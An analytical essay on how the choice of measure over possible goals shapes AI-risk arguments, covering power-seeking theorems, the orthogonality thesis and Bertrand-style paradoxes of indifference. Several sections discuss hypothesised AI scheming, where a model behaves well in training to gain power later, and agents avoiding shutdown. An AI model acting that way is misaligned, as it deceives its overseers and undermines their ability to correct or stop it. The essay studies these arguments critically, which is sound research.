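# How the choice of measure over possible goals drives conclusions in alignment arguments

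## Goals, probability measures and three arguments about AI

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often make claims about "most" of the goals an AI system could have. They argue that most goals would give a capable system a reason to gather power, that most would be bad for people if the system achieved them, or that most would lead it to behave well in training for the wrong reasons. There are infinitely many possible goals, so counting cannot settle these claims. They require a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of goals. Different measures give different answers, so the conclusions of these arguments depend a good deal on which measure the writer chooses.

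### Two ways to write down a goal

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, starts from a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For example, a cleaning robot might have the states docked, cleaning and off. The action "leave" moves it from docked to cleaning, "power down" moves it from docked or cleaning to off, and "stay" keeps it in its current state. No action moves it out of the off state. A state that the system can never leave is called a terminal state, and researchers often model shutdown as one.

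A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent accumulates these numbers over time. For example, the robot might receive 1 for every step it spends cleaning and 0 for every other step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "when docked, leave; when cleaning, stay". The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. A robot that starts docked and follows the policy above collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Powering down collects nothing, and no other policy does better than 9, so leaving the dock is optimal. If the robot instead received 1 for every step it spent off and 0 for cleaning, powering down at once would be optimal and worth 9.

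Decision theory uses a utility function instead. It assigns a number to each final outcome or whole world, such as 1 for a clean house, 0.4 for a half-clean one and 0 for a dirty one. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An even chance of a clean or a dirty house has expected utility 0.5, which beats a certain half-clean house at 0.4. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, prefers this setting partly because the other one assumes that the agent's goal is to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, one for each time step. "Clean each room exactly once" cannot be expressed that way unless the state includes a record of the rooms already cleaned. A utility function over whole histories can express it directly.

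A goal can be written as a list of numbers, one for each state or outcome. For example, a reward function on ten states is a point in ten-dimensional space, and the reward functions with a given property form a region whose size we can measure.

### From a measure over goals to a measure over behaviour

A measure assigns sizes to sets so that the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up. Counting, length and volume are all measures. If the whole space has size 1, the measure is a probability measure.

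Counting does not work for comparing infinite sets of goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, accepts that an infinite space of goals needs a measure, but adds that a neural network on a real computer has only finitely many parameter settings, which one could literally count. Counting them would still be a choice of measure, because it gives every setting the same weight, and a finite set does not have to be weighted equally.

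Once there is a measure over goals, a measure over behaviour follows mechanically. For each goal, work out what the agent would do. Then collect all the goals under which it would do some particular thing; the measure of that collection is the probability of the behaviour. In symbols, with μ as the measure over reward functions R,

P(a) = μ({R : action a is optimal under R}).

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define this quantity in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and call it the optimality probability of an action. When two actions tie, both count as optimal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. In one example, an agent stands at a fork. Going left has optimality probability 1 if all the probability is on a reward function that rewards only the first state on the left, and 0 if it is all on one that rewards only the first state on the right. Turner and colleagues remark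 that what optimal policies tend to look like seems to depend on one's prior beliefs, and their power-seeking theorems are an attempt to find something that holds regardless of those beliefs.

An argument about what most goals would lead to therefore has four parts:

1. A space of goals, such as all reward functions on a given set of states.
2. A measure on that space.
3. A map from goals to behaviour, usually the assumption that the agent does whatever maximises its reward or expected utility in a given environment.
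4. A set of behaviours, such as "avoids shutdown", whose probability is the conclusion.

Gallow's inquiry follows this pattern closely. He takes the set of all functions from possible worlds to numbers, spreads "our probability distribution" over it, stipulates a decision, and asks which act to expect from an ideally rational agent. He stipulates the decision because he knows a natural way to spread probability over desires but not over decisions. Gallow asks readers who object to his distribution over desires to tell him which one to use instead when someone claims that an AI's desires are likely to favour seeking power. That seems fair, since anyone who uses the word "likely" has assumed some distribution, even if only tacitly.

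The third part faces a separate objection. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it to some degree, and that a system can push towards an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. This is a serious objection to many arguments about AI risk, but it would still apply if everyone agreed on the measure.

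### Where the three arguments need a measure

The first argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different final goals would find the same means worth pursuing. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that certain means, such as survival and resources, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that these means would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. The phrase "a wide range" already requires some rough notion of size, and "likely" requires a probability measure. The second claim also doesn't simply follow from the first. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals,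 but that he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so it doesn't require a measure over goals. A measure becomes necessary when someone concludes that an advanced system's goals will *probably* be bad. Gallow supplies the missing step, which is to treat the system's desires as a random sample from all possible desires unless someone designs them carefully. He grants this for the sake of argument, but notes that training a system for a task might well make a desire to perform that task more likely than the alternatives. Grace's outline of the standard case for AI risk includes a similar step, in which training goes wrong and produces "randomly aberrant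 goals" that are probably disastrous.

The counting argument is about schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of their own (the older term for this is deceptive alignment). A great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, whereas a non-schemer that performs equally well in training needs a fairly specific goal. So, in the version Carlsmith examines, we should expect training to produce a schemer unless there is some further reason not to. This argument needs a measure over goals that makes it meaningful to say there are "more" schemers, and that is related closely enough to how training works for "more" to imply "more likely".

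### An agent with ten possible endings

A toy case shows how much depends on the second part of the scheme. Suppose an agent chooses once among ten states, one of which is shutdown, and then stays there forever. Staying in a state with reward r from the next step on is worth γr/(1 − γ), so at any discount rate γ above 0, the best choice is the state with the highest reward.

Rewards drawn independently from the same distribution are called independent and identically distributed. If the ten rewards are drawn this way from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, ties have probability zero. Nothing distinguishes shutdown from the other nine states, so each state has a 1/10 chance of having the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 10%, and the agent avoids it with probability 90%.

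The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, since a bell curve also gives 1/10, or on the states' values being independent. The calculation assumes only that there are no ties and that the measure stays the same when the states swap their values. A measure with the second property is called permutation-symmetric, and Tarsney includes this property in his definition of a "randomly generated" utility function.

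Next, put 95% of the probability on a single reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, and leave the remaining 5% spread as before. The agent now avoids shutdown only if its reward function comes from that 5%, and even then only nine times in ten:

0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

The chance of avoiding shutdown has fallen from 90% to 4.5%. In general, if the goal that favours shutdown has probability w, the chance of avoiding shutdown is 0.9 × (1 − w), which is below one half when w is above 4/9, or about 44%.

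Both versions have the same states, actions and space of reward functions, and the agent is equally skilled at maximising reward. Nine-tenths of that space by volume still favours some state other than shutdown, so it remains true, in terms of volume, that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Yet the agent will now very probably shut down.

The 95% is invented, and no one has shown that designers can hit a target that reliably. The even spread over ten states is also invented. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and some readers will feel the same about a 4.5% chance, or about one in 22. The 1/10 also depends on an earlier decision to divide the world into ten cases. Bertrand's paradox is the classic example of how such decisions affect the answer, because the probabilities for a random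 chord of a circle depend on how the chord is chosen.

### Credence and frequency

Whether 10% or 95.5% is the right probability for shutdown depends on what the probability describes. It may be a credence, which is the degree of belief of an observer who lacks information. A credence held before seeing any evidence is a prior. The probability may instead be the frequency with which a real process, such as a training run repeated with different random seeds, produces an agent with each kind of goal.

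Tarsney clearly intends a credence. He uses random generation to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, and he says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems are random or close to it. Turner and colleagues' paper supports both readings. They describe the distribution over reward functions as representing prior beliefs, but they acknowledge in a footnote that some of the reward functions they count may be empirically more likely than others. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. But they add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may find it hard to avoid bad incentives.

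The two readings lead to different predictions. Imagine a thousand runs of one training process, each of which produces a ten-state agent. An observer who knows nothing about the process might be 90% confident that the first agent will avoid shutdown. For all she knows, the process gives nearly the same result every time, so her 90% could consist of 90% confidence that all thousand agents will avoid shutdown and 10% confidence that none will. She therefore need not predict that about 900 will avoid it, and seeing a handful of runs would change her mind a great deal. A frequency of 90% is a fact about the process, and it means that roughly 900 of the thousand agents should avoid shutdown. If she learned this frequency, she should be 90% confident that the next agent will avoid shutdown.

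Credences should also reflect whatever else the observer knows. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent system would want or do: from the competence of its designers, from the human template if it is built by copying a brain, and from instrumental reasons common to many goals. Competent design makes the intended goal more probable, and copying a brain does the same for human motives. Only the third way is meant to work for someone who knows almost nothing about the system's final goals. Spreading probability evenly over goals suits that person, but it is strange to keep doing so once one knows about the designers' competence or the human template.

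Thorstad's objection concerns how often agents end up with particular values, or at least how easily they could have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a perfectly good value function, but not one he could easily have ended up with. Adding blackmail and murder as options multiplies the permutations that favour a crime without making him much likelier to have criminal values. He thinks the same is true of an agent that can learn values and has had reasonably well-chosen, if imperfect, training. He seems right to warn against reading a count of permutations as a frequency. His more optimistic conclusion about AI also requires that training shape an agent's values at least roughly as upbringing shapes a person's. Turner and colleagues' model does not include training, so it can neither support nor refute that premise.

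Carlsmith finds both readings in the counting argument for scheming. One is that training picks among the models that perform well as if it were drawing from a uniform distribution. This is a claim about frequency, and it is false if training favours some kinds of model over others. The other is that each of these models should get the same credence because nobody knows which ones training favours. Anyone who takes this reading has to explain why credence should be divided equally among individual models rather than among kinds of model. The choice matters because schemers may far outnumber other models but are only one kind.

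## Why "equally likely" depends on how goals are described

Someone who divides credence equally among possible goals is usually relying on the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. He held that if we know of no reason to favour one alternative over another, they are equally probable relative to what we know. The principle is hard to fault for a shuffled pack of cards or a prize behind one of three doors, because everyone agrees on what the alternatives are.

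Treating alternatives as equally likely gives conflicting results when people can list them in more than one way. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With three alternatives, France gets probability 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2. Goals have the same problem. Without using any knowledge about AI, indifference gives a good goal probability 1/2 if we list an AI system's possible goals as good for people or not, and 1/3 if we list them as good, bad or neutral for people.

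Always using the finest possible list doesn't settle such cases for continuous quantities. Each single value has probability zero and only ranges of values have positive probability, so we have to say which ranges are equally large.

### The cube factory and the random chord

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, imagines a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If we spread probability evenly over edge lengths, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. The same cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimetres, and an edge of at most 1 cm means a face of at most 1 square centimetre, so an even spread over face areas gives 1/4. An even spread over volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that we could also use other powers of the length. An even spread over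 the k-th power gives (1/2)^k, so by choosing a positive k we can get any answer strictly between 0 and 1.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known case in the late 1880s. He asked how likely a randomly chosen chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and spread the other end evenly around the circumference. The chord is longer if the other end lands on the arc between the two opposite corners, which is 1/3 of the circumference.
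- Pick a radius and spread the chord's crossing point evenly along it, with the chord at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if it crosses the inner half, so the probability is 1/2.
- Spread the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has 1/4 of the area.

All three methods treat every direction alike. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference requires nothing else here, and that every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with that requirement.

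Some philosophers accept the principle of indifference but deny that it applies to these cases. According to Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Roger White argues that in the paradoxical examples we do not have equal reason to believe the competing alternatives. Novack rejects White's premises but also thinks the principle is true. Even if one of them is right, the principle can't provide a measure for cases it doesn't apply to.

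### The change-of-variables formula

The arithmetic behind these paradoxes is simple. Let x be a continuous quantity with probability density p(x), and let y be another description of the same quantity, such as the area of a face instead of the length of an edge. A small range of x must have the same probability as the matching range of y, so

p(y) = p(x) · |dx/dy|.

The factor |dx/dy|, called the Jacobian, measures how much a small range shrinks or stretches when we change the description. With several variables, it is the absolute value of the determinant of a matrix of partial derivatives. If the density of x is flat, the density of y is flat only if the Jacobian is constant, which means the graph of y against x is a straight line.

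For the cubes, a flat density over lengths from 0 to 2 cm is 1/2 everywhere. The area is a = l², so dl/da = 1/(2√a), and the density over areas is 1/(4√a), which is higher for small areas than for large ones. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, the same answer we got from the lengths. The two descriptions agree as long as we choose one density and convert it properly. The contradiction comes from also demanding a flat density over areas, which would mean a density of l/2 over lengths and so make large cubes more likely than small ones.

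The three chord methods are likewise three densities for the distance r between the chord and the centre of the circle, here with radius 1:

| What we spread evenly | Density of r | Chance of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|
| Second endpoint, around the circumference | 2/(π√(1 − r²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 1/2 |
| Midpoint, over the area | 2r | 1/4 |

Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues more generally that on a continuous set, the principle can only give equal probability to subsets of equal size, so applying it requires first choosing a measure of size. Lengths on a ruler have an obvious measure, but Shackel argues that the set of chords has no natural one. It is hard to see why the set of goals would have one.

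### How close is a random goal to the intended one?

Suppose designers have a particular utility function in mind, and we want to know how likely a random one is to be fairly similar. If we subtract the average from a utility function's list of numbers, so that they sum to zero, the list becomes an arrow in a space with one dimension fewer than there are outcomes. The angle between two arrows is a natural measure of similarity, because its cosine is the correlation between the two lists. The angle is 0 degrees for identical goals, 90 for uncorrelated ones and 180 for exactly opposite ones. An angle of 60 degrees corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

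If we spread probability evenly over angles from 0 to 180 degrees, the chance of landing within 60 degrees of the target is 1/3. If we instead spread it evenly over directions in three dimensions, the chance is 1/4, because the directions within 60 degrees of the target form a cap that covers (1 − cos 60°)/2 of a sphere's surface.

For n dimensions, the Jacobian gives the angle θ a density proportional to sin^(n−2) θ. There are far more directions at right angles to the target than close to it, and the imbalance grows quickly with n. The chance of being within 60 degrees is

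∫₀^60° sin^(n−2) θ dθ ÷ ∫₀^180° sin^(n−2) θ dθ.

If goals are represented as directions chosen uniformly at random, about 5.9% of them lie within 60 degrees of the intended goal in ten dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the share is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million. About 92% of directions are then within 10 degrees of a right angle to the intended goal, so most random goals are almost uncorrelated with it.

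Of the two measures, the one that makes all angles equally likely is the worse description of ignorance. In 100 dimensions, it gives directions 10 degrees from the target a density more than 10⁷⁴ times as high as directions at right angles to it. Nobody ignorant of the target would do this. But designers do aim at a target, and a measure that singles it out may be appropriate for someone who knows that. The result also depends on the number of dimensions, which comes from listing 101 outcomes and letting the utility of each vary freely. If a system's utilities depended on only ten features of the world, the relevant probability might be closer to one in 17.

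None of these numbers is the probability that a system is safe. An agent that maximises utility will seek the outcome it ranks highest, which could be terrible even if its utilities correlate well with the intended ones across all outcomes.

### What counts as one goal

So far each utility function has counted separately, but many utility functions describe the same preferences. Multiplying the earlier utilities of a clean, half-clean and dirty house by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 9 and 5. An even chance of a clean or a dirty house is now worth 10, which is still more than the 9 for a guaranteed half-clean house. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant, called a positive affine transformation, never changes which gamble the agent prefers. It seems reasonable to treat all functions related this way as a single goal.

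We could pick one representative from each group, but there are several ways to do so. One way is to give the best of three outcomes the value 1 and the worst the value 0, and treat every value in between as equally likely for the middle outcome. The middle value then has a 50% chance of lying between 0.25 and 0.75. If we instead represent each set of preferences as an arrow and treat all directions as equally likely, the chance is about 54%. The difference is small here, but the two methods disagree even though both count each set of preferences exactly once.

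Reward functions have further duplicates. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards that can depend on the transition from one state to the next. They showed that one can choose any number Φ(s) for each state s and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, without changing which policies are optimal. This is potential shaping. It works because the added terms cancel along any path except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

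In the earlier example, the robot gets 1 for each step of cleaning, with γ = 0.9. If Φ is 10 for the cleaning state and 0 for the others, the robot instead gets 9 for leaving its dock, nothing for each step that it continues to clean, and −9 for powering down from the cleaning state. Leaving the dock and cleaning forever is still worth 9. The two reward functions have the same optimal behaviour, but someone who read them would probably describe one as a goal of cleaning and the other as a goal of leaving the dock and never powering down.

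The number of duplicates depends on what we want to predict. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave various things computed from it unchanged. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policies, but it does change the behavior of an agent that sometimes makes mistakes and makes them less often when they lose more reward. Doubling the rewards increases the loss from every mistake, so the agent makes fewer of them.

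The same robot shows how the choice of unit affects a claim about shutdown. It starts docked, and we ask how many of its possible goals lead it to avoid the off state forever.

- **Reward functions.** If the rewards for the three states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, off has the highest reward with probability 1/3. The robot avoids it with probability 2/3.
- **Preference orderings.** There are 13 ways to rank three states if we allow ties. Off is strictly below the top in 7 of them, or 54%. It is the sole favourite in 3, and in the other 3 it ties for first place, so the robot could go either way.
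- **Policies.** The robot has three options when docked and two when cleaning, which makes six policies. Three of them avoid the off state, or 50%.

The first two differ because ties are negligible among the reward functions but make up a large share of the rankings. The count of policies does not depend on goals.

### Infinitely many outcomes

When there are infinitely many outcomes, a uniform measure may not exist. In an infinite-dimensional space, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one along each axis. A uniform measure would have to give all the small balls the same size, since each is a shifted copy of the others. If that size were positive, the big ball would have infinite size. If it were zero, the whole space would have size zero, because in the standard cases countably many small balls cover it.

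Equal shares of probability also fail for a countably infinite list, such as all the goals that a finite computer program can specify. The shares must add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if each is the same positive number and to zero if each is zero. Simplicity priors avoid this by giving shorter programs more weight, though which programs count as short depends on the programming language.

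One can still draw the utility of each world independently from some fixed distribution. This is a legitimate measure even for infinitely many worlds, but it makes the values of nearly identical worlds unrelated, so moving one grain of sand would typically change a world's value as much as rearranging everything in that world.

### Can symmetry pick out the right measure?

A common response to Bertrand is that his question is incomplete, and that each way of picking the chord gives it one answer. Van Fraassen objects that this gives up the principle of indifference, whose purpose was to supply probabilities when information is missing.

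Shackel considers averaging over all possible measures, which he calls meta-indifference. But an average needs weights, so it requires a measure over measures, and the same paradox arises in choosing that one. The reply that good goals are rare under *almost any* measure that nobody has rigged faces this difficulty too, because "almost any" also requires weights. It would be safer to name a family of measures and show that good goals are rare under every one of them.

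Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried to show that Bertrand's question has a unique answer. The question doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes required an answer that doesn't depend on them. Ignoring orientation means the density depends only on the distance r from the centre. Ignoring size means the density of r must be proportional to r^(q−1) for some positive q, and the chance of a longer chord is then (1/2)^q. This rules out the method with evenly spread endpoints, but allows an even spread over distances (q = 1) or over midpoints (q = 2). Ignoring position leaves only q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the predictions very well.

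Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries. The meaning of ignoring the circle's position depends on how one imagines the chord being picked, and Jaynes always imagined picking it by throwing a straw. Shackel similarly concludes that Jaynes solved a narrower problem about lines that extend across the whole floor. This seems right, and it makes Jaynes's experiment weaker support for the principle of indifference, though his prediction about straws is still a good one.

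Jaynes wrote that having no reason to prefer one event to another does not make the two occur equally often, and that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords. His prediction applied to a thrower whose aim is poor compared with the size of the circle. Similarly, an even spread over goals would predict the results of training if training were just as poorly aimed.

Another approach is to find a prior that doesn't depend on the units. For a positive quantity x, this prior has a density proportional to 1/x, which is the same as an even spread over log x. It is an example of a Jeffreys prior. Van Fraassen shows that it solves the cube problem if we exclude sizes near zero. For edges between 1 and 3 cm, the chance that the edge is at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or about 63%. Using the area of a face instead doubles both logarithms, so the answer stays the same.

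But the method fails for mixtures, as van Fraassen explains with an objection from Peter Milne. A glass holds 10 cc of water and wine, with at least 1 cc of each. The chance that it is at least half water is about 27% if we spread probability evenly over the logarithm of water's share, but 50% if we use the logarithm of the ratio of water to wine. The same problem arises for a system that gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to another aim, with at least a tenth for each. The chance that welfare gets at least half the weight would be about 27% or 50%, depending on whether we apply the method to welfare's share or to the ratio of the two weights.

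One could defend 50% by noting that nothing distinguishes water from wine, so swapping them should leave the probabilities unchanged. Norton accepts this kind of argument but shows that there are too many such symmetries. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it equally well by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²), and applying either rule twice returns x. If replacing x with 1 − x must leave the probabilities unchanged, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. If the second replacement must also leave them unchanged, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Together, these requirements mean that x has zero probability of lying between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points leaves no probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

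Jeffreys also had a more general rule, which sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. This quantity measures how well data would distinguish nearby values of a parameter. Its square root changes by exactly the Jacobian factor when we change variables, so people who use different variables still get the same probabilities. For a system that obeys each shutdown request with an unknown probability p, the rule gives about a 20% chance that p is below 0.1, compared with 10% for a flat density. However, the prior depends on what data we plan to collect. To apply the rule to goals, we need a model of the behaviour we would observe, and the rule can't divide probability among goals that would never lead to different observations.

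### Entropy, imprecision and known causes

As a step towards less arbitrary priors, Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, recommends choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy that fit what we know. The entropy of a list of probabilities is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and it is highest when they are all equal. Suppose there are ten possible goals, and we know only that a system has a 60% chance of getting the intended one. The rule then gives each of the other nine about 4.4%. Unlike plain indifference, it takes account of evidence about the designers' skill, but the 4.4% still depends on listing ten goals.

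For continuous quantities, entropy changes with the choice of variables unless we specify a reference measure, so we still have to choose a measure. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom find that maximum entropy handles Bertrand's chord problem no better than the principle of indifference does, and that it creates an additional paradox.

Norton would stop representing complete ignorance by a probability distribution. He would give the same "ignorance" value to every claim that could be true or false, even when one claim is a special case of another. Probabilities can't work like this because they have to add up. Others would use a range of probabilities, possibly from 0 to 1. This avoids inventing information, and ignorance alone would then support neither the claim that a random goal is probably harmful nor the claim that it is probably harmless.

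However, allowing the full range of prior odds can make learning impossible. If the prior odds of a harmful goal could be anything from zero to infinity, they still could be after evidence multiplies them by ten. A narrower range avoids this, but someone has to justify its limits.

The remaining option is to find out how the thing in question comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a good precedent from physics. Suppose that two particles can each be in one of two states, and that all possible arrangements are equally likely. If we can tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, and the chance that both are in the same state is 1/2. If only the number of particles in each state matters, there are three arrangements and the chance is 2/3. If two particles can't share a state, there is one arrangement and the chance is 0. Photons follow the second way of counting,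 electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first, which physicists could not have learned by thinking about indifference.

Training produces an AI system's goals, so it seems the most promising source of a measure if the aim is to predict what those goals will be. We still have to make assumptions about how results from the systems we have observed extend to new ones. Van Fraassen makes a similar point about symmetry arguments in general. They can give a unique answer once we have a model, but choosing which features to include is already a substantive assumption.

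### Tests for a measure over goals

A claim about most goals should rest on a measure whose total is 1, which excludes an even spread over all computer programs.

The conclusion should also hold when the goals are described differently, or there should be a reason to prefer one description. One can test this by starting again with an even spread over another reasonable variable. Converting the original density with the Jacobian can't test it, because the conversion always preserves the probabilities. If a probability moves from 1/3 to one in 20 million, as it did for the angles, the result depends mostly on the choice of variable, and that choice needs its own defence.

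Anyone counting goals must also decide whether to count equivalent reward functions once or separately. Counting them once makes sense if the claim is about what agents want. If the claim is about what a process will produce, there may be a good reason to count them separately, because a process that picks parameter settings at random would produce a goal more often if more settings led to it.

Choosing a measure with a symmetry means assuming that certain differences between goals don't affect how likely they are, and this assumption should be consistent with what we know. Treating all directions in the space of goals alike means assuming that the designers' intentions are irrelevant, which makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about those intentions.

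Finally, we can test the measure on existing systems. If goals are spread evenly over directions in 100 dimensions, any trained system has a one in 20 million chance of having a goal that correlates at 0.5 or better with the intended one. If even a few systems turn out to have goals that close to the ones they were trained for, the measure describes training badly, even if it expresses ignorance well.

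## Orthogonality: from possible goals to probable goals

These tests don't apply to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it is about which agents could exist, not how likely they are. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an extremely capable system could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of pi. Many people go further and conclude that a highly capable system would *probably* have a goal that is bad for people, but they have not always said which measure they are using.

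### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This narrow definition lets him avoid arguing about whether some goals are irrational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if every fully rational being would act on moral truths once it understood them, a system might plan brilliantly without that kind of understanding.

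Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, excludes goals that are too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Both works describe what kinds of exceptions there are without claiming that they are rare, which would require a measure over possible goals.

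Whether something exists doesn't depend on how we label it. If we label every number between 0 and 1 by its square, 0.5 is called 0.25, but it is still there. A uniform distribution over either set of labels gives that point probability zero, even though it exists. Similarly, redescribing the space of goals can change how common sand-counting agents look, but not whether they are possible.

Arbital, a reference site to which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed, supports the thesis with a simple thought experiment in its article *Orthogonality Thesis*. Aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and a system that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. The article adds that the space of possible designs also includes nice AIs. The thesis therefore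 gives some reason for both hope and worry, because people could build a nice AI, but an AI that wasn't nice would not automatically become nice by getting smarter.

In his paper, Bostrom comes closer to a claim about probability when he writes that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This claim is not part of the orthogonality thesis, and whether it is true depends on how people build AI. It is plausible if a programmer writes the goal by hand, but much less obvious if the system learns from human writing.

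### How possibility became probability

*Counting Arguments and AI* (Gyges, 2026) traces the stronger claim to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on "mind design space", the space of all possible minds. Yudkowsky considered minds specifiable in a trillion bits or less. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 such specifications. He argued that a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that some property holds for at least one of them has that many chances to be true.

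The 2008 passage doesn't assume a measure, because claims about "all" and "some" don't need one. But a huge number of possible minds doesn't guarantee that at least one has a given property. No mind has found an even prime greater than 2, however many minds there are. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by restricting himself to logically consistent properties, so we need another argument to establish consistency. We also can't infer from the number what most minds are like. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and it explicitly leaves open that most designs might share some property.

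By 2013 Yudkowsky was making a claim about probability. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing with the galaxy that we would find worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to happen to want a civilisation of beings with interesting lives. That claim requires a measure over possible goals, which the quoted passage doesn't supply.

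Arbital's *Random utility function* supplies a measure over goals. It gives each utility function U a weight of 2^−K(U), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes U. Ten extra bits make a utility function 1,024 times less likely. Arbital claims that, with very high probability, even the best outcome attainable under a utility function drawn this way would have almost no value. It rejects the alternative of drawing a separate random value for each outcome, because no agent could feasibly pursue the resulting utility function. Arbital's random agent is therefore quite different from Tarsney's, whose utility function comes from a permutation-symmetric measure.

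Arbital also says that a random utility function is not the utility function of an agent picked at random from those that actually exist. Its claim therefore becomes a prediction about the systems that companies build only if we also assume that training picks goals roughly as a random draw of programs would.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a prediction about trained systems. According to a passage that Gyges quotes, a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Taken literally, this covers every possible training method, but a more charitable reading limits it to anything like current techniques, as the book's best-known sentence does. That reading also fits MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of difficulties, in which Yudkowsky denied that any of them made success impossible in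 principle. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* divides the book's argument into steps: current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, the world these AIs most want will be basically valueless to people, and superintelligent AIs will be able to get what they want. A measure over goals matters for the first two steps.

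The book's website defends the first step with the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. According to *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…?*, the AI might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or some mixture of these, any of which could get the barn painted. The relevant space is much smaller than the space of all minds because it contains only drives that do well in training. The appropriate measure would be how often training produces each set of drives, but the website doesn't estimate this.

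For the second step, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* lists ways in which an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still produce a bad future. It might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. These are good reasons to doubt that a little caring would be enough. Without a measure over the ways an AI could care, however, the length of the list doesn't establish how probable a bad future is.

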